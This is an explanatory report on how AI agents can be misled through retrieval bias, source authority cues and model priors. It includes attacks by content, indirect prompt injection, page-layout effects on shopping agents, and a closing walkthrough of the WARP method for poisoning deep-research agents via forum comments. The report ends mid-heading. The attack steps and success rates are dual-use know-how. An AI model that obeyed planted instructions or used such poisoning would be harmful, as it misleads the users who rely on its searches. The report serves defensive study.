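# The cognitive attack surface of AI agents: retrieval bias, source authority and model priors

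## What is the cognitive attack surface of an AI agent?

The cognitive attack surface of an AI agent is the set of systematic weaknesses in how the agent finds information, weighs it and makes assumptions that an adversary can exploit. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by searching, reading, calling tools and acting. Developers want agents to manage email, look things up and buy things. In a chapter on the economics of agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues treat them as market participants that search, negotiate and transact for a person. The word "agent" has no agreed boundary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges this in an issue brief and uses a working description based on tool use and goals.

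In computer security, an attack surface is all the points where an outsider could try to get into a system, take data out of it or change what it does. A web server's attack surface includes its open ports, its login page and the software libraries it runs. For an agent, *Attack Surface (Agent)*, a glossary entry by the vendor Prefactor, adds tools, memory, context sources and the company that provides the model. The cognitive part of the surface is what an attacker can use while the software runs as designed and without stealing a password, for example by using a misleading web page to get the agent to buy the wrong product.

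### What an agent works with

An AI agent is built around a foundation model, a large neural network that its developer has trained on a vast body of text for others to use in many ways. Training sets the model's weights, billions of numbers that normally stay fixed while the agent works on a task. A model prior is a belief, preference or default that these weights encode before the agent looks anything up, for example about pumps, airlines or the reputation of newspapers.

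Everything else has to reach the model through its context, the text it processes when producing its next output. The context holds the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the agent), the user's request, the pages the agent has fetched and the results of its tool calls. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, so no hard barrier separates the user's instructions from text on a stranger's website. Piccardo, Italiano and Martino (2026), in *The Agentic Kill Chain*, regard this ambiguity between instructions and data as inherent in how the models process language, and they doubt that a patch can remove it.

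Retrieval determines which outside text enters the context. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the common design. A retriever converts the query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of stored passages, and adds the closest passages to the context. Closeness measures similarity in subject and wording, so a false page about pumps can match a question about pumps as closely as a true one.

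Each component added to an agent gives attackers another way in. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) divides a single agent into model, memory, design patterns, tools and guardrails, and treats all five as dual-use. Memory gives an agent persistence but also creates privacy risks, and tools let it act but also let its errors affect the outside world. The paper ranks the model as the top target for attack.

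### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a small brewery asks an agent to buy a replacement pump that costs under £2,000 and needs as little maintenance as possible. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, selects a tool, executes and updates the state until it has met the goal, run out of budget or refused. For a purchase, it helps to split the loop into smaller steps of planning, searching, reading, judging and acting.

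The agent plans before it reads anything, so it relies on priors in the model's weights about what a pump normally costs, which makers are worth considering and what "low maintenance" means. These priors shape the search terms. If the model associates brewery pumps with two large brands, it may put those brands into the query and exclude a third maker with a better pump before comparing any products.

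The search determines what the agent sees. The engine might return ten results out of thousands, and the agent might open three. Nothing on the other pages can influence the purchase, however accurate it is. Retrieval bias occurs when this selection systematically favours some content for reasons other than truth or usefulness.

Then the agent reads the pages and finds that they disagree. The maker promises on its own site that the product will run for five years without a service. A glossy comparison site repeats the promise. A repair technician writes on a forum that the seals fail after two years. The agent has to decide how much weight to give each source, and it has few clues, such as a name, a citation or a formal tone. An unreliable source can have these authority cues too. Priors now affect the agent's judgment a second time, because it falls back on them where the pages don't cover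 something, and sometimes where the pages contradict each other.

Acting adds little new information, but it makes the error more harmful. It can also carry the error into the next round, which starts from the agent's updated state. If a presumption narrowed the first search, the pages returned will tend to agree with it, and that agreement then looks like confirmation.

"Believe", "judge" and "presume" are shorthand here for how much a piece of text, or a tendency in the weights, changes the model's output. They imply nothing about whether the model has an inner life.

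The brewery could end up with the wrong pump even without an attacker, because ordinary marketing, an outdated review and a popular brand would be enough to mislead the agent. An attacker only needs to exploit the same weaknesses. SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface*, a column by an executive at the security firm Cato Networks, describes a hypothetical agent looking for a supplier. The agent's search results repeatedly praise one company, call it the gold standard and amplify doubts about its competitors. The column reports no actual case, but its scenario shows that such an attack would consist of a lot of text that looks like ordinary commercial text.

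### Instructions and data

Most research on manipulated agents has dealt with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in material that the agent will read. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025), a position paper with a simulated test of nineteen models, argues that the command is unnecessary. The attacker can supply biased, misleading or false information and let the agent draw the conclusion. Schlichtkrull calls this an attack by content and places it in a table that classifies attacks by whether they reach the model directly or through material it retrieves, and whether they consist of instructions or data.

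| | Direct: the attacker is the user | Indirect: the attacker writes something the agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious instructions** | Classic prompt injection: the user types a command meant to override the model's rules | Indirect prompt injection: a web page contains a command and the agent carries it out |
| **Malicious data** | Persuasive adversarial prompt: the user wraps a forbidden request in a touching story | Attack by content: a web page offers a false bargain and the agent pays for it |

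The user in the left-hand column is trying to get something from the model that its developer forbids, while the user in the right-hand column is the victim and may never learn that a third party was involved.

Schlichtkrull illustrates the difference between the two right-hand cells with two notices that an agent might find while shopping for airline tickets. Both offer a ticket for £100 on the seller's own website. The first also includes an order to ignore competitors even when they are cheaper, and the second includes a promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent that keeps to its user's wishes should disregard the order, whether or not the price is real. The second notice contains no order, and its wording doesn't show whether the promise is true. If it is, the ticket costs £10 and the agent would serve its user badly by ignoring it, but if the promise is a lie, the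 user pays £90 more than the agent expected.

This explains why a filter that looks for hidden commands can't catch an attack by content, and why developers can't simply train the susceptibility away. An agent that was never persuaded by anything it read would be useless for research or shopping, and Schlichtkrull explicitly calls persuadability a feature. The difficulty is in judging which content should persuade the agent.

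Some evidence suggests that defenses against hijacking do not necessarily protect an agent from misleading evidence. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) covers six systems that answer questions from databases, four open-source and two commercial. It reports that the commercial systems resisted many hijacking attempts but remained exposed to misleading evidence. Two products are too few to establish a general rule, but we would expect this pattern if developers have focused on defending against malicious commands.

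Some attacks belong partly to both rows of the table. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* studies instructions that attackers hide in the elements of a web interface and combine with persuasion techniques. Across six models, these attacks diverted the agent in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1, and small changes to the interface or the surrounding text often doubled the success rate. Schlichtkrull's own table entry for an attack by content, an offer of free flights for life in return for a transfer of bitcoin, also comes close to telling the agent what to do. A workable test is whether the text would still be an attack if it were true. The refund notice would then be a good offer, but the test can't be applied to the order to ignore cheaper competitors, because an order is neither true nor false.

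Even that test needs a correction, because an attack by content must leave the agent with a false belief but can do so using only true statements. Schlichtkrull's definition includes omitted details and one-sided presentation. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) describes an attack that adds a single qualification, grounded in the source material, which leads the agent to a wrong conclusion without stating it. The attack worked across eighteen victims in two domains, even though the agent still had access to all the original evidence.

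The text doesn't have to be deliberately deceptive, either. Schlichtkrull grades documents by intention, from rumours that happen to be wrong, through satire, to disinformation aimed at people and finally "botbait", disinformation written specifically to fool agents. The brewery's agent cannot tell from the page what the writer intended, and a sincere mistake can affect the order in the same way as a deliberate lie.

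### A simple model of three ways in

The simple probability model below shows how seeing, believing and presuming combine. It is an aid to thought and is not meant to describe how language models compute.

Take one claim that matters for the purchase, say that the pump runs for five years without a service. Express the initial confidence in it as odds, the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each source then contributes a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable it is that the source would say what it says if the claim were true than if it were false. A ratio of 3 speaks for the claim, a ratio of 1/3 speaks equally strongly against it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. Bayes' theorem gives

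posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of source 1 × ratio of source 2 × …

with one factor for every source the agent has read. Suppose the prior probability is 0.20, so the prior odds are 0.20/0.80, or 1/4. The comparison site supports the claim with a ratio of 3 and the technician opposes it with a ratio of 1/3. The two cancel out, and the probability stays at 0.20. An attacker who wants the claim believed can interfere in any of three places.

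| What the attacker changes | Prior odds | Supporting source | Opposing source | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| Hides the opposing source | 1/4 | 3 | not read | 3/4 | 0.43 |
| Makes the supporter look more authoritative | 1/4 | 9 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.43 |
| Raises the prior to 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All three together | 1 | 9 | not read | 9 | 0.90 |

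No single change raises the claim above even odds, so an agent that acts only on claims it considers more likely true than false would withstand each one alone. Any two together are enough to make it act on the claim. The weakest pair, hiding the opponent and inflating the supporter, gives odds of 9/4, or a probability of 0.69. Because the factors multiply (3 × 3 × 4 = 36), testing one weakness at a time can make an agent seem more robust than it is.

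Only one of the two routes to 0.43 involves an error of judgement. An agent that wrongly triples the weight of a glossy website could correct the mistake by judging its sources better. But if the agent never saw the technician's post, 0.43 is the right answer given what it read. In principle, a careful agent could treat the absence of complaints as a clue, but it would need some idea of what its search left out.

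The agent should multiply the ratios only if each source adds independent evidence. Copies of the same assertion should together count roughly as much as one. Suppose the attacker puts the supporting claim on four more websites and the agent gives each of the five copies a ratio of 3. With the technician's objection still included, the odds rise to 1/4 × 3⁵ × 1/3, or about 20, and the probability rises to 0.95.

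Real models also depart from the formula in other ways. For instance, the formula's factors can come in any order, but the order of the input affects a language model's output. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which performance fell when the relevant information was in the middle of a long input instead of at its beginning or end. This effect doesn't fit naturally among the three changes. One could call it a distorted likelihood ratio, but the distortion doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

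### Rival maps of the same ground

The term "cognitive attack surface" has no settled definition, and published taxonomies rarely draw the same boundaries. Piccardo and colleagues use it for the machinery through which an agent takes in information, which consists of the context window, the attention mechanism that determines which parts of the input count most, and the ambiguity between instructions and data. They map attacks onto a loop from military strategy (observe, orient, decide, act) and name indirect prompt injection as the main documented form of attack at the "observe" stage. Their evidence for the framework as a whole is one worked scenario, a financial fraud that passes through several agents.

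*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) uses the phrase differently, to cover seven categories of reasoning failure. (The title adds trust and autonomy to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional goals of computer security.) One category, "memory and source interference", covers models that accept a planted falsehood as fact, which is close to the question of whom an agent believes. "Authority hallucination" is less relevant than its name suggests, because it refers to models that invent citations. The other five are gradual poisoning of a conversation, conflicting goals, confusion about roles, overload, and emotional framing. None of the seven covers bias in what an agent finds.

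Aydin supports the categories with 12,180 trials on seven unnamed model architectures. In the median architecture, planted errors got through in 56% of cases. Aydin acknowledges that the trials left out the retrieval layer and that laboratory conditions may not match real attacks. The risk scores are easier to misread than the raw rates because Aydin rescales them so that the lowest of the seven categories receives 0 and the highest 10. Role confusion therefore has an inherent risk score of 0.00, even though the attack on it succeeded in about 22% of trials at the median.

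Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort what they call agent traps into six classes by target: perception, reasoning, memory and learning, action, the dynamics between many agents, and the human overseer. An attack by content fits best under reasoning, which includes biased phrasing and framing that work "without issuing overt commands". But that class also includes malicious instructions disguised as educational or hypothetical material, while fabricated facts in a document store fall under memory and learning. A false claim about a pump would therefore change class if it moved from a web page into the brewery's own files.

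Their evidence comes from other people's studies and varies a great deal from class to class. For hidden instructions, they cite attacks with measured success rates. In one study of 280 web pages, commands in the underlying code altered a model's summary in 15–29% of cases, depending on the model. For biased phrasing, most of the studies they cite measure a bias without staging an attack, which leaves open how well an adversary could exploit it. In one, shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories.

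Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. The paper, however, describes the last two classes, multi-agent traps and traps aimed at the overseer, as "more theoretical". Both statements can be true if a laboratory demonstration counts as documentation, but the paper's wording is a better guide to the present danger.

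Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, have the broadest evidence base. They screened 186 sources, kept 98 and extracted 284 distinct attacks, which they sorted by causal mechanism into eight classes. The largest class is attacks through tools and their descriptions, with 70, followed by prompt injection with 57, tampered skills and software supply chains with 51, and poisoned memory and document stores with 34. No class is named for attacks by content, partly because the selection rules excluded ordinary errors and bias and required an effect beyond an undesirable text response. A planted review could therefore qualify as an attack if it led an agent to order the wrong pump, but probably not if the agent only recommended the pump.

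Their account of how an attack unfolds is still useful. Someone inserts content, the agent encounters and selects it, and then the agent interprets it. Action follows, then possibly persistence and spread, and finally detection and recovery. At the interpretation stage, they write, an agent may treat untrusted content as an instruction, as evidence or as authority. Prompt injection exploits the first reading, and attacks by content exploit the other two.

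The figure of 284 depends heavily on what one accepts as a separate attack. Two coders worked through the sources independently and produced 367 different attack records between them, of which they shared 164, or 45%. The classes look fairly dependable, since the coders chose the same class for 79% of the 159 shared records that both had fully classified. Truong-Le and colleagues say that the numbers reflect the literature and not how often attacks happen in the world.

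Another review shows how much the division matters. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) screened 743 records, kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and sorted them by layer. They put 66% of the papers in the perception layer, which includes prompt injection, and only 4.7% in the action layer, which includes the misuse of tools. Truong-Le and colleagues rank tools first. The disagreement probably comes more from how the reviews were done than from the agents themselves. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari count papers, while Truong-Le and colleagues count attacks and extend their review into July 2026. A misleading tool description could also be classified under either perception or tools.

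### What the attacker can do

An attacker needs very little access to attack an agent through content. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish five kinds of adversary, including insiders, people who tamper with software the agent depends on, and people who have taken over a service it uses. The relevant kind here is the "malicious content provider", who controls some data the agent might consume and need not be a user of the agent. In the brewery's case, this could be a pump maker, a marketing agency or anyone with an account on a public forum.

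The general assumption is that the attacker can publish new text on the public web and edit pages that are open to the public, such as wikis and comment sections, but can't alter the model's weights, its system prompt or the workings of the search engine. A system's trusted computing base is the set of components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include in it the weights, the system prompt, the secret store, the safeguards around tool execution and the index of any private document collection. They place external content and tool outputs outside it and advise developers to treat both as hostile. A public search engine doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the attacker can't change its code but can influence its rankings, which depend partly on what pages contain.

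An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access. Attackers can often test a text on a publicly available model before posting it, but even this may be unnecessary. The truthful qualifications in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* remained effective when the attacker got no feedback from the victim.

An attacker's aims can also be modest. Schlichtkrull separates attacks meant to make the agent act, attacks meant to make it pass on a message that influences its user, and attacks meant to enlist it against somebody else. A pump maker would be satisfied with either of the first two. Attacks on training data and on an agent's memory relax the assumption about access, because the attacker's text ends up in the weights or the stored memory and can outlast the page that first carried it.

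## What decides which sources and options an agent sees?

Retrieval bias arises in ordinary search, even without an attacker. A page can influence an agent's decision only if the agent's query matches it, the search engine ranks it near the top, the agent opens it and the model gives weight to the relevant sentence. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a useful page with an 80% chance of passing each of five steps would affect the decision only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

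### From the query to the context

An agent begins by turning its task into search terms, and its starting assumptions can keep it from finding the evidence that would correct them. To find out where agents lose such evidence, Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 short documents. Ten models had to search and open documents before answering. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The share of trials in which GPT-5.6 Sol's searches turned up evidence against that answer fell by 41 percentage points, and its accuracy fell by 42. The documents and search tool were the same with and without the suggestion, so the loss must have come from what the model searched for or how soon it stopped. Claude Opus 5 found the opposing evidence as often as before and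 answered just as accurately. Claude Haiku 4.5 also found it as often but lost 15 points of accuracy, so its errors arose at a later step.

Fruitless work can also narrow an agent's later search. After ten steps down a dead end, Opus 5 switched to a productive line of search 15 percentage points less often than after ten neutral steps. The drop was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and zero for MiniMax M2.5.

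The query then goes to an index, the search engine's stored copy of the pages it has collected. The index may not include pages that are behind a login or went online an hour ago. A fast method selects candidates from the index, and a ranker puts them in order. The ranker is often a slower model that reads the query and each candidate together. The agent normally receives only the top of that list.

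An agent decides which search results to open from a title and a line or two of text for each. Xiao and Yu tested this step with a results page that held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document, and allowed the agent up to three tool calls. With the misleading document listed first, Opus 5 opened the correct one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never adopted the wrong answer in those 58, but it did so in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 of 200 trials and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them. Getting Opus 5 to open more pages might therefore help a lot, while GPT-5.6 Sol would probably gain little. The wrong-answer rates may be somewhat too high, because the measure counts any incorrect answer that mentions the wrong candidate.

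Software that fetches pages for an agent often cuts long ones to fit the context, and the model does not attend evenly to what remains. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) compares OpenAI models as reviewers of conference papers. Only a small share of the weaknesses GPT-5 listed were about the appendix, but the share was much larger for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at every conference. This shows that the part of a document that counts most can change from one model generation to the next. It doesn't prove that the newer reviews are worse, because flaws in an appendix can be real.

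### How a similarity score ranks two pages

Many search systems pick their candidates by comparing embeddings, a method known as dense retrieval. A neural network called an encoder produces the embeddings, which are vectors of several hundred numbers or more. The usual score is the dot product of the query's vector q and the document's vector d:

score(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

The engine computes the document vectors in advance, which lets it search millions of pages quickly. The encoder therefore has to compress a whole page into one vector before anyone asks a question about it.

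Suppose the brewery's agent searches for how long the seals last on a K40 pump. For simplicity, let each vector have only three numbers, which represent how much a text concerns the K40, seals and anything else. The numbers in a real embedding don't have such clear meanings. The encoder gives each sentence a vector, then averages the vectors across the page. The first page is a two-sentence advertisement that names the K40 in each sentence but never mentions seals. The second is a technician's five-sentence post that says in one sentence that the K40's seals fail after two years.

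| Text | K40 | Seals | Other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Advertisement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Technician's answering sentence alone | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Technician's whole post | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The advertisement scores 0.80 and the technician's post scores 0.20, although only the post contains the answer. The post's four other sentences dilute the one with the answer. The advertisement avoids this because its second sentence is also about the K40. If that sentence were about delivery times instead, the advertisement's score would fall to 0.40.

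Developers often split long pages into short passages before encoding them. Here, the sentence that answers the question would then score 1.00 and rank first. But suppose the technician named the pump at the top of the post and later wrote only that "the seals fail after two years". That passage would have the vector (0, 1, 0) and score 0.60, so the advertisement would rank first again.

### Short, literal and early matches

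Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested for these effects in real retrievers. They used a dataset that marks which sentence of a Wikipedia article states which fact to build pairs of documents that differed in one respect, with 250 queries for each test. The retrievers scored a sentence containing the answer higher on its own than when the rest of its article followed it. They also scored documents higher when the answer came at the beginning, when a name was spelled exactly as in the query, and when the name was repeated. Repetition had the weakest effect of the four.

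None of these preferences is absurd, since both documents in each of those pairs contained the answer and a reader might also want the shorter one. But the retrievers often responded more to these surface features than to the presence of an answer. One version of the retriever Contriever, trained without human relevance labels, did not favour the answering document at all.

A harsher test made retrievers choose between the features and the answer. One document named the subject of the query repeatedly but left out the answer, and the other had the answering sentence in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated article. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document repeated the title and mentioned mixed reviews, while the second named the publisher in the middle of a text about a town in Nigeria. Each of the eight retrievers chose the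 document with the answer in fewer than 10% of pairs, with rates from 0.4% to 8.0%. When Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o the document without the answer, it did about as well as with no document. With the other document, it answered 93.6% of the questions correctly.

Few real articles about a town contain a fact about a video game, so these percentages don't estimate how often a search engine fails. A real search also returns several results, and a good ranker can correct some of the first stage's errors, but it can't restore a page that the first stage left out.

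### A taste for machine-written text

Retrievers can also favour text because a language model wrote it. Dai and colleagues found that retrievers ranked machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning, and called this source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the finding for four retrievers and noticed that all four had trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. They then compared retrievers before and after that training, using human passages and rewrites by Llama 2. They measured bias as the difference between the ranking scores of human and machine text, divided by their sum. Before the MS MARCO training, Contriever favoured human text by 19.9% on scientific claims and 17.7% on general questions. Afterwards, it favoured machine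 text by 25.5% and 22.6%. Before the training, other retrievers favoured human text on some datasets and machine text on others.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, which tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on almost every dataset, while general-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. The preference persisted when the researchers lengthened the machine-written passages, which are often shorter, so length is unlikely to explain it.

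Their explanation starts from the training data. The passages that people had marked as relevant were, on average, more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection and used slightly more specific words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to recognise the style of relevant passages will also favour machine-written ones. But predictability alone explains at most about 0.1% of the variation in the retrievers' scores, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.03. Xion and Nejdl also found it a poor guide. The retrievers are probably relying on style more broadly.

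The models that choose among the results also tend to prefer machine-written text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. They showed each pair in both orders. When GPT-4 had written the machine version, the models chose it in 89% of product pairs, 78% of paper pairs and 70% of film pairs. Human judges, who did not know which text was which, chose the machine version in 36%, 61% and 58% of pairs, respectively. This comparison matters because if people shared the models' preference, the machine's text might simply be better. However, the human figures are the weakest part of the study because they come from only 13 research assistants, six for each type of item. For film summaries written by GPT-3.5, there was no real difference between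 people's and models' preferences.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the same data and found no clear evidence that models favour their own prose. They chose their own text 1.9 points more often than each writer's general appeal and each chooser's habits would predict. The 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the data can't rule out a small effect. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on its business. If the taste is shared, a seller needs only one version of a text to appeal to several models. However, all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

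### What a shopping agent picks

Shopping agents also see a selection of products, and the page layout affects which one they choose. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a mock online store with eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the positions, assigned "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock tags at random, and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because the positions and tags were random, they could separate the effects of position and tags on the agents' choices from the effect of product quality.

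They fitted a model in which each feature adds an amount β to a product's appeal. For a product that the agent would otherwise choose with probability p, the new probability is

p′ = p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β)

The table applies this to a product that starts at 10%. The row and price figures follow from the published coefficients.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
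|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gets the "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gets the "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Costs 10% more | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Gains 0.1 in average rating | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models favoured lower prices and higher ratings, as one would want. But for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top.

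Allouah and colleagues still found large position effects when they repeated the experiment with a plain text list, so the effect doesn't come from how the models process images. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

### Position effects in later studies

Research suggests that the size of the position effect depends heavily on the model and the task. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models recommended the fifth hotel on a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents and people chose songs from randomly ordered lists, and most models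 showed little position bias, less than people did.

Order matters even less when one answer is clearly right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options on 633 logical-reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than half a point.

The order of search results still affects newer models. In the experiment with three-document results pages, Xiao and Yu found that listing the misleading document first made Opus 5 adopt the wrong answer 26 points more often than listing the correct one first. For GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was 45.5 points. When they gave the models all the evidence in full, they detected no effect of order in nine of the ten. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because it changed more than the need to search, and several models often declined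 to choose during the search. Still, it fits with the law-school result. A capable model can ignore the order of texts it has in full, but an agent with few tool calls left has to use the order to decide what to read.

Position bias can also hide other preferences. If an experimenter alternates the order of two products, an agent that always takes the first option will choose each product half the time and appear indifferent. Żatuchin found that the rate of choosing the first option ranged from 11% to 92% across different parts of the AI–AI bias data.

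### When a preference becomes a bias

A ranker has to prefer something, and a preference for short pages or highly rated products can serve the user well if the favoured feature still predicts quality once people optimise for it. Suppose 60% of good pumps have a well-written description but only 20% of bad ones do. A well-written description then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the pump being good, and an agent that starts at a probability of 0.20 should move to 0.43. If the makers of bad pumps improve their descriptions until 60% are well written too, the ratio falls to 1. The agent should then stay at 0.20, and if it still moves to 0.43, its preference has become a bias.

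Machine-written prose probably fails this test already, since any seller can get a fluent description from a language model for almost nothing. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description to attract a particular shopping agent, and told it not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Most rewrites had no detectable effect, but one raised the share by 23.6 points. The agents may have been responding to useful facts that the old descriptions left out.

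That reply doesn't work where the facts stay the same. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) compared two matching products, one described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other as returned by 1 in 10 buyers. To measure a cue's strength, they raised the price of the favoured product until the agent chose it only half the time. The positive wording produced one of the largest price premiums in their tests, although both descriptions give the same return rate. Most of the models were of the GPT-4o generation. The method also separates cues that look equally strong at equal prices. Six cues won at least 95% of choices, but the premiums that cancelled them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

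Position is harder to judge. It is unrelated to quality in a randomised experiment, but a real shop may put its best products first, so an agent that favours the top row could be making a reasonable guess. The column preferences are difficult to defend in the same way, because three models that read the same page favoured different columns. Sellers can't simply write the "Overall Pick" badge into their descriptions, so it can remain informative as long as the shop awards it on merit. If the shop began to sell the badge, an agent that responds to it as strongly as Gemini 2.5 Flash did would be badly misled.

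## How can an attacker get content in front of an agent?

An attacker can publish a new page and try to get search engines to rank it, or add text to a page that agents already find. Adding text is often easier because the page already appears in search results. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this second method at Cornell Tech on deep-research agents, which answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. In their attack, WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), one sentence on a public forum can put an invented product into reports across a whole topic.

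### Closed collections and the open web

Earlier research mostly studied a simpler target, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the retriever searches a stored collection, such as a company's internal documents. Zou, Geng and colleagues developed PoisonedRAG, an attack that places a few false texts in the collection so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer to a particular question.

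Each false text has to be similar enough to the question for the retriever to select it, and it has to produce the attacker's chosen answer once it is in the context. A text that merely repeated the question might be retrieved without producing that answer, and a persuasive text about the wrong subject would not be retrieved.

Zhang and colleagues object that this kind of attack assumes write access, although outsiders usually can't add documents to a private or curated collection. On the open web, anyone can publish a text, but an agent may never find it. A deep-research agent also writes its own search queries, which vary from run to run, so the attacker can't tailor a text to them.

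### Pages that keep coming back

WARP gets around this because different questions on a topic often lead to the same few pages. Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions through three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, including cancelling an Xfinity internet contract, brunch in Detroit and dating apps for divorced men over 50. All three systems used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

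User-generated content made up 16.7% of the URLs retrieved by Co-STORM, 18.7% of those retrieved by STORM and 23.4% of those retrieved by OmniThink. More than half of it came from Reddit in each system. The researchers chose topics where people rely on forum advice and where manipulation could benefit an attacker, so these shares don't describe web searches in general.

An attacker also needs to know which page to alter. For that, Zhang and colleagues define the recurrence of a page u:

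ρ(u) = questions in the cluster for which the agent retrieves u / all questions in the cluster

A page's recurrence is the share of questions in a cluster for which a system retrieves it, so a page retrieved for 8 of 11 questions has a recurrence of about 0.73. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a cluster comparing two vacuum cleaners, a recurrence of 1. Co-STORM retrieved 54 public pages for at least two questions in the same cluster, STORM retrieved 163 and OmniThink retrieved 40. Each system had at least one such page in at least 10 of the 11 clusters. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 of these pages, so an edit to one of them could reach users of both systems.

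Commercial systems hide most of what they retrieve, so Zhang and colleagues could count only what these systems cited. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research (three citations in 176 reports). Gemini also cited at least one recurring public page in every cluster. OpenAI's low figure may reflect a policy about what to cite, and the system could be retrieving many more forum threads than it lists.

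### The attack in three stages

The attacker first searches for a topic in many different ways and notes which publicly editable pages keep appearing. They then write a short passage that promotes something, fits the style of the page and is relevant to the whole topic rather than a single question. Finally, they post it as a comment or an edit. The attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask, what the agent will search for or which model it runs on.

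Zhang and colleagues simulated the third stage without changing anything on the live web. Their software intercepted each agent's search results and added the attacker's text whenever the agent retrieved a targeted page on its own. In the main test, it appended about 13 words to the snippet, the line or two that a search engine shows with each result. The text promoted things that don't exist, including a Mexican restaurant in Austin.

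The simulation leaves out some real obstacles. A moderator might delete the comment, and the search engine might take weeks to index it or show a different sentence in the snippet. Zhang and colleagues also picked their targets from the agents' own search logs, which an outside attacker wouldn't normally have. But they always put the text at the end, which they consider the worst position for the attacker. An attacker who used fake votes to push a comment to the top of a thread might do better.

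### Exposure times mention

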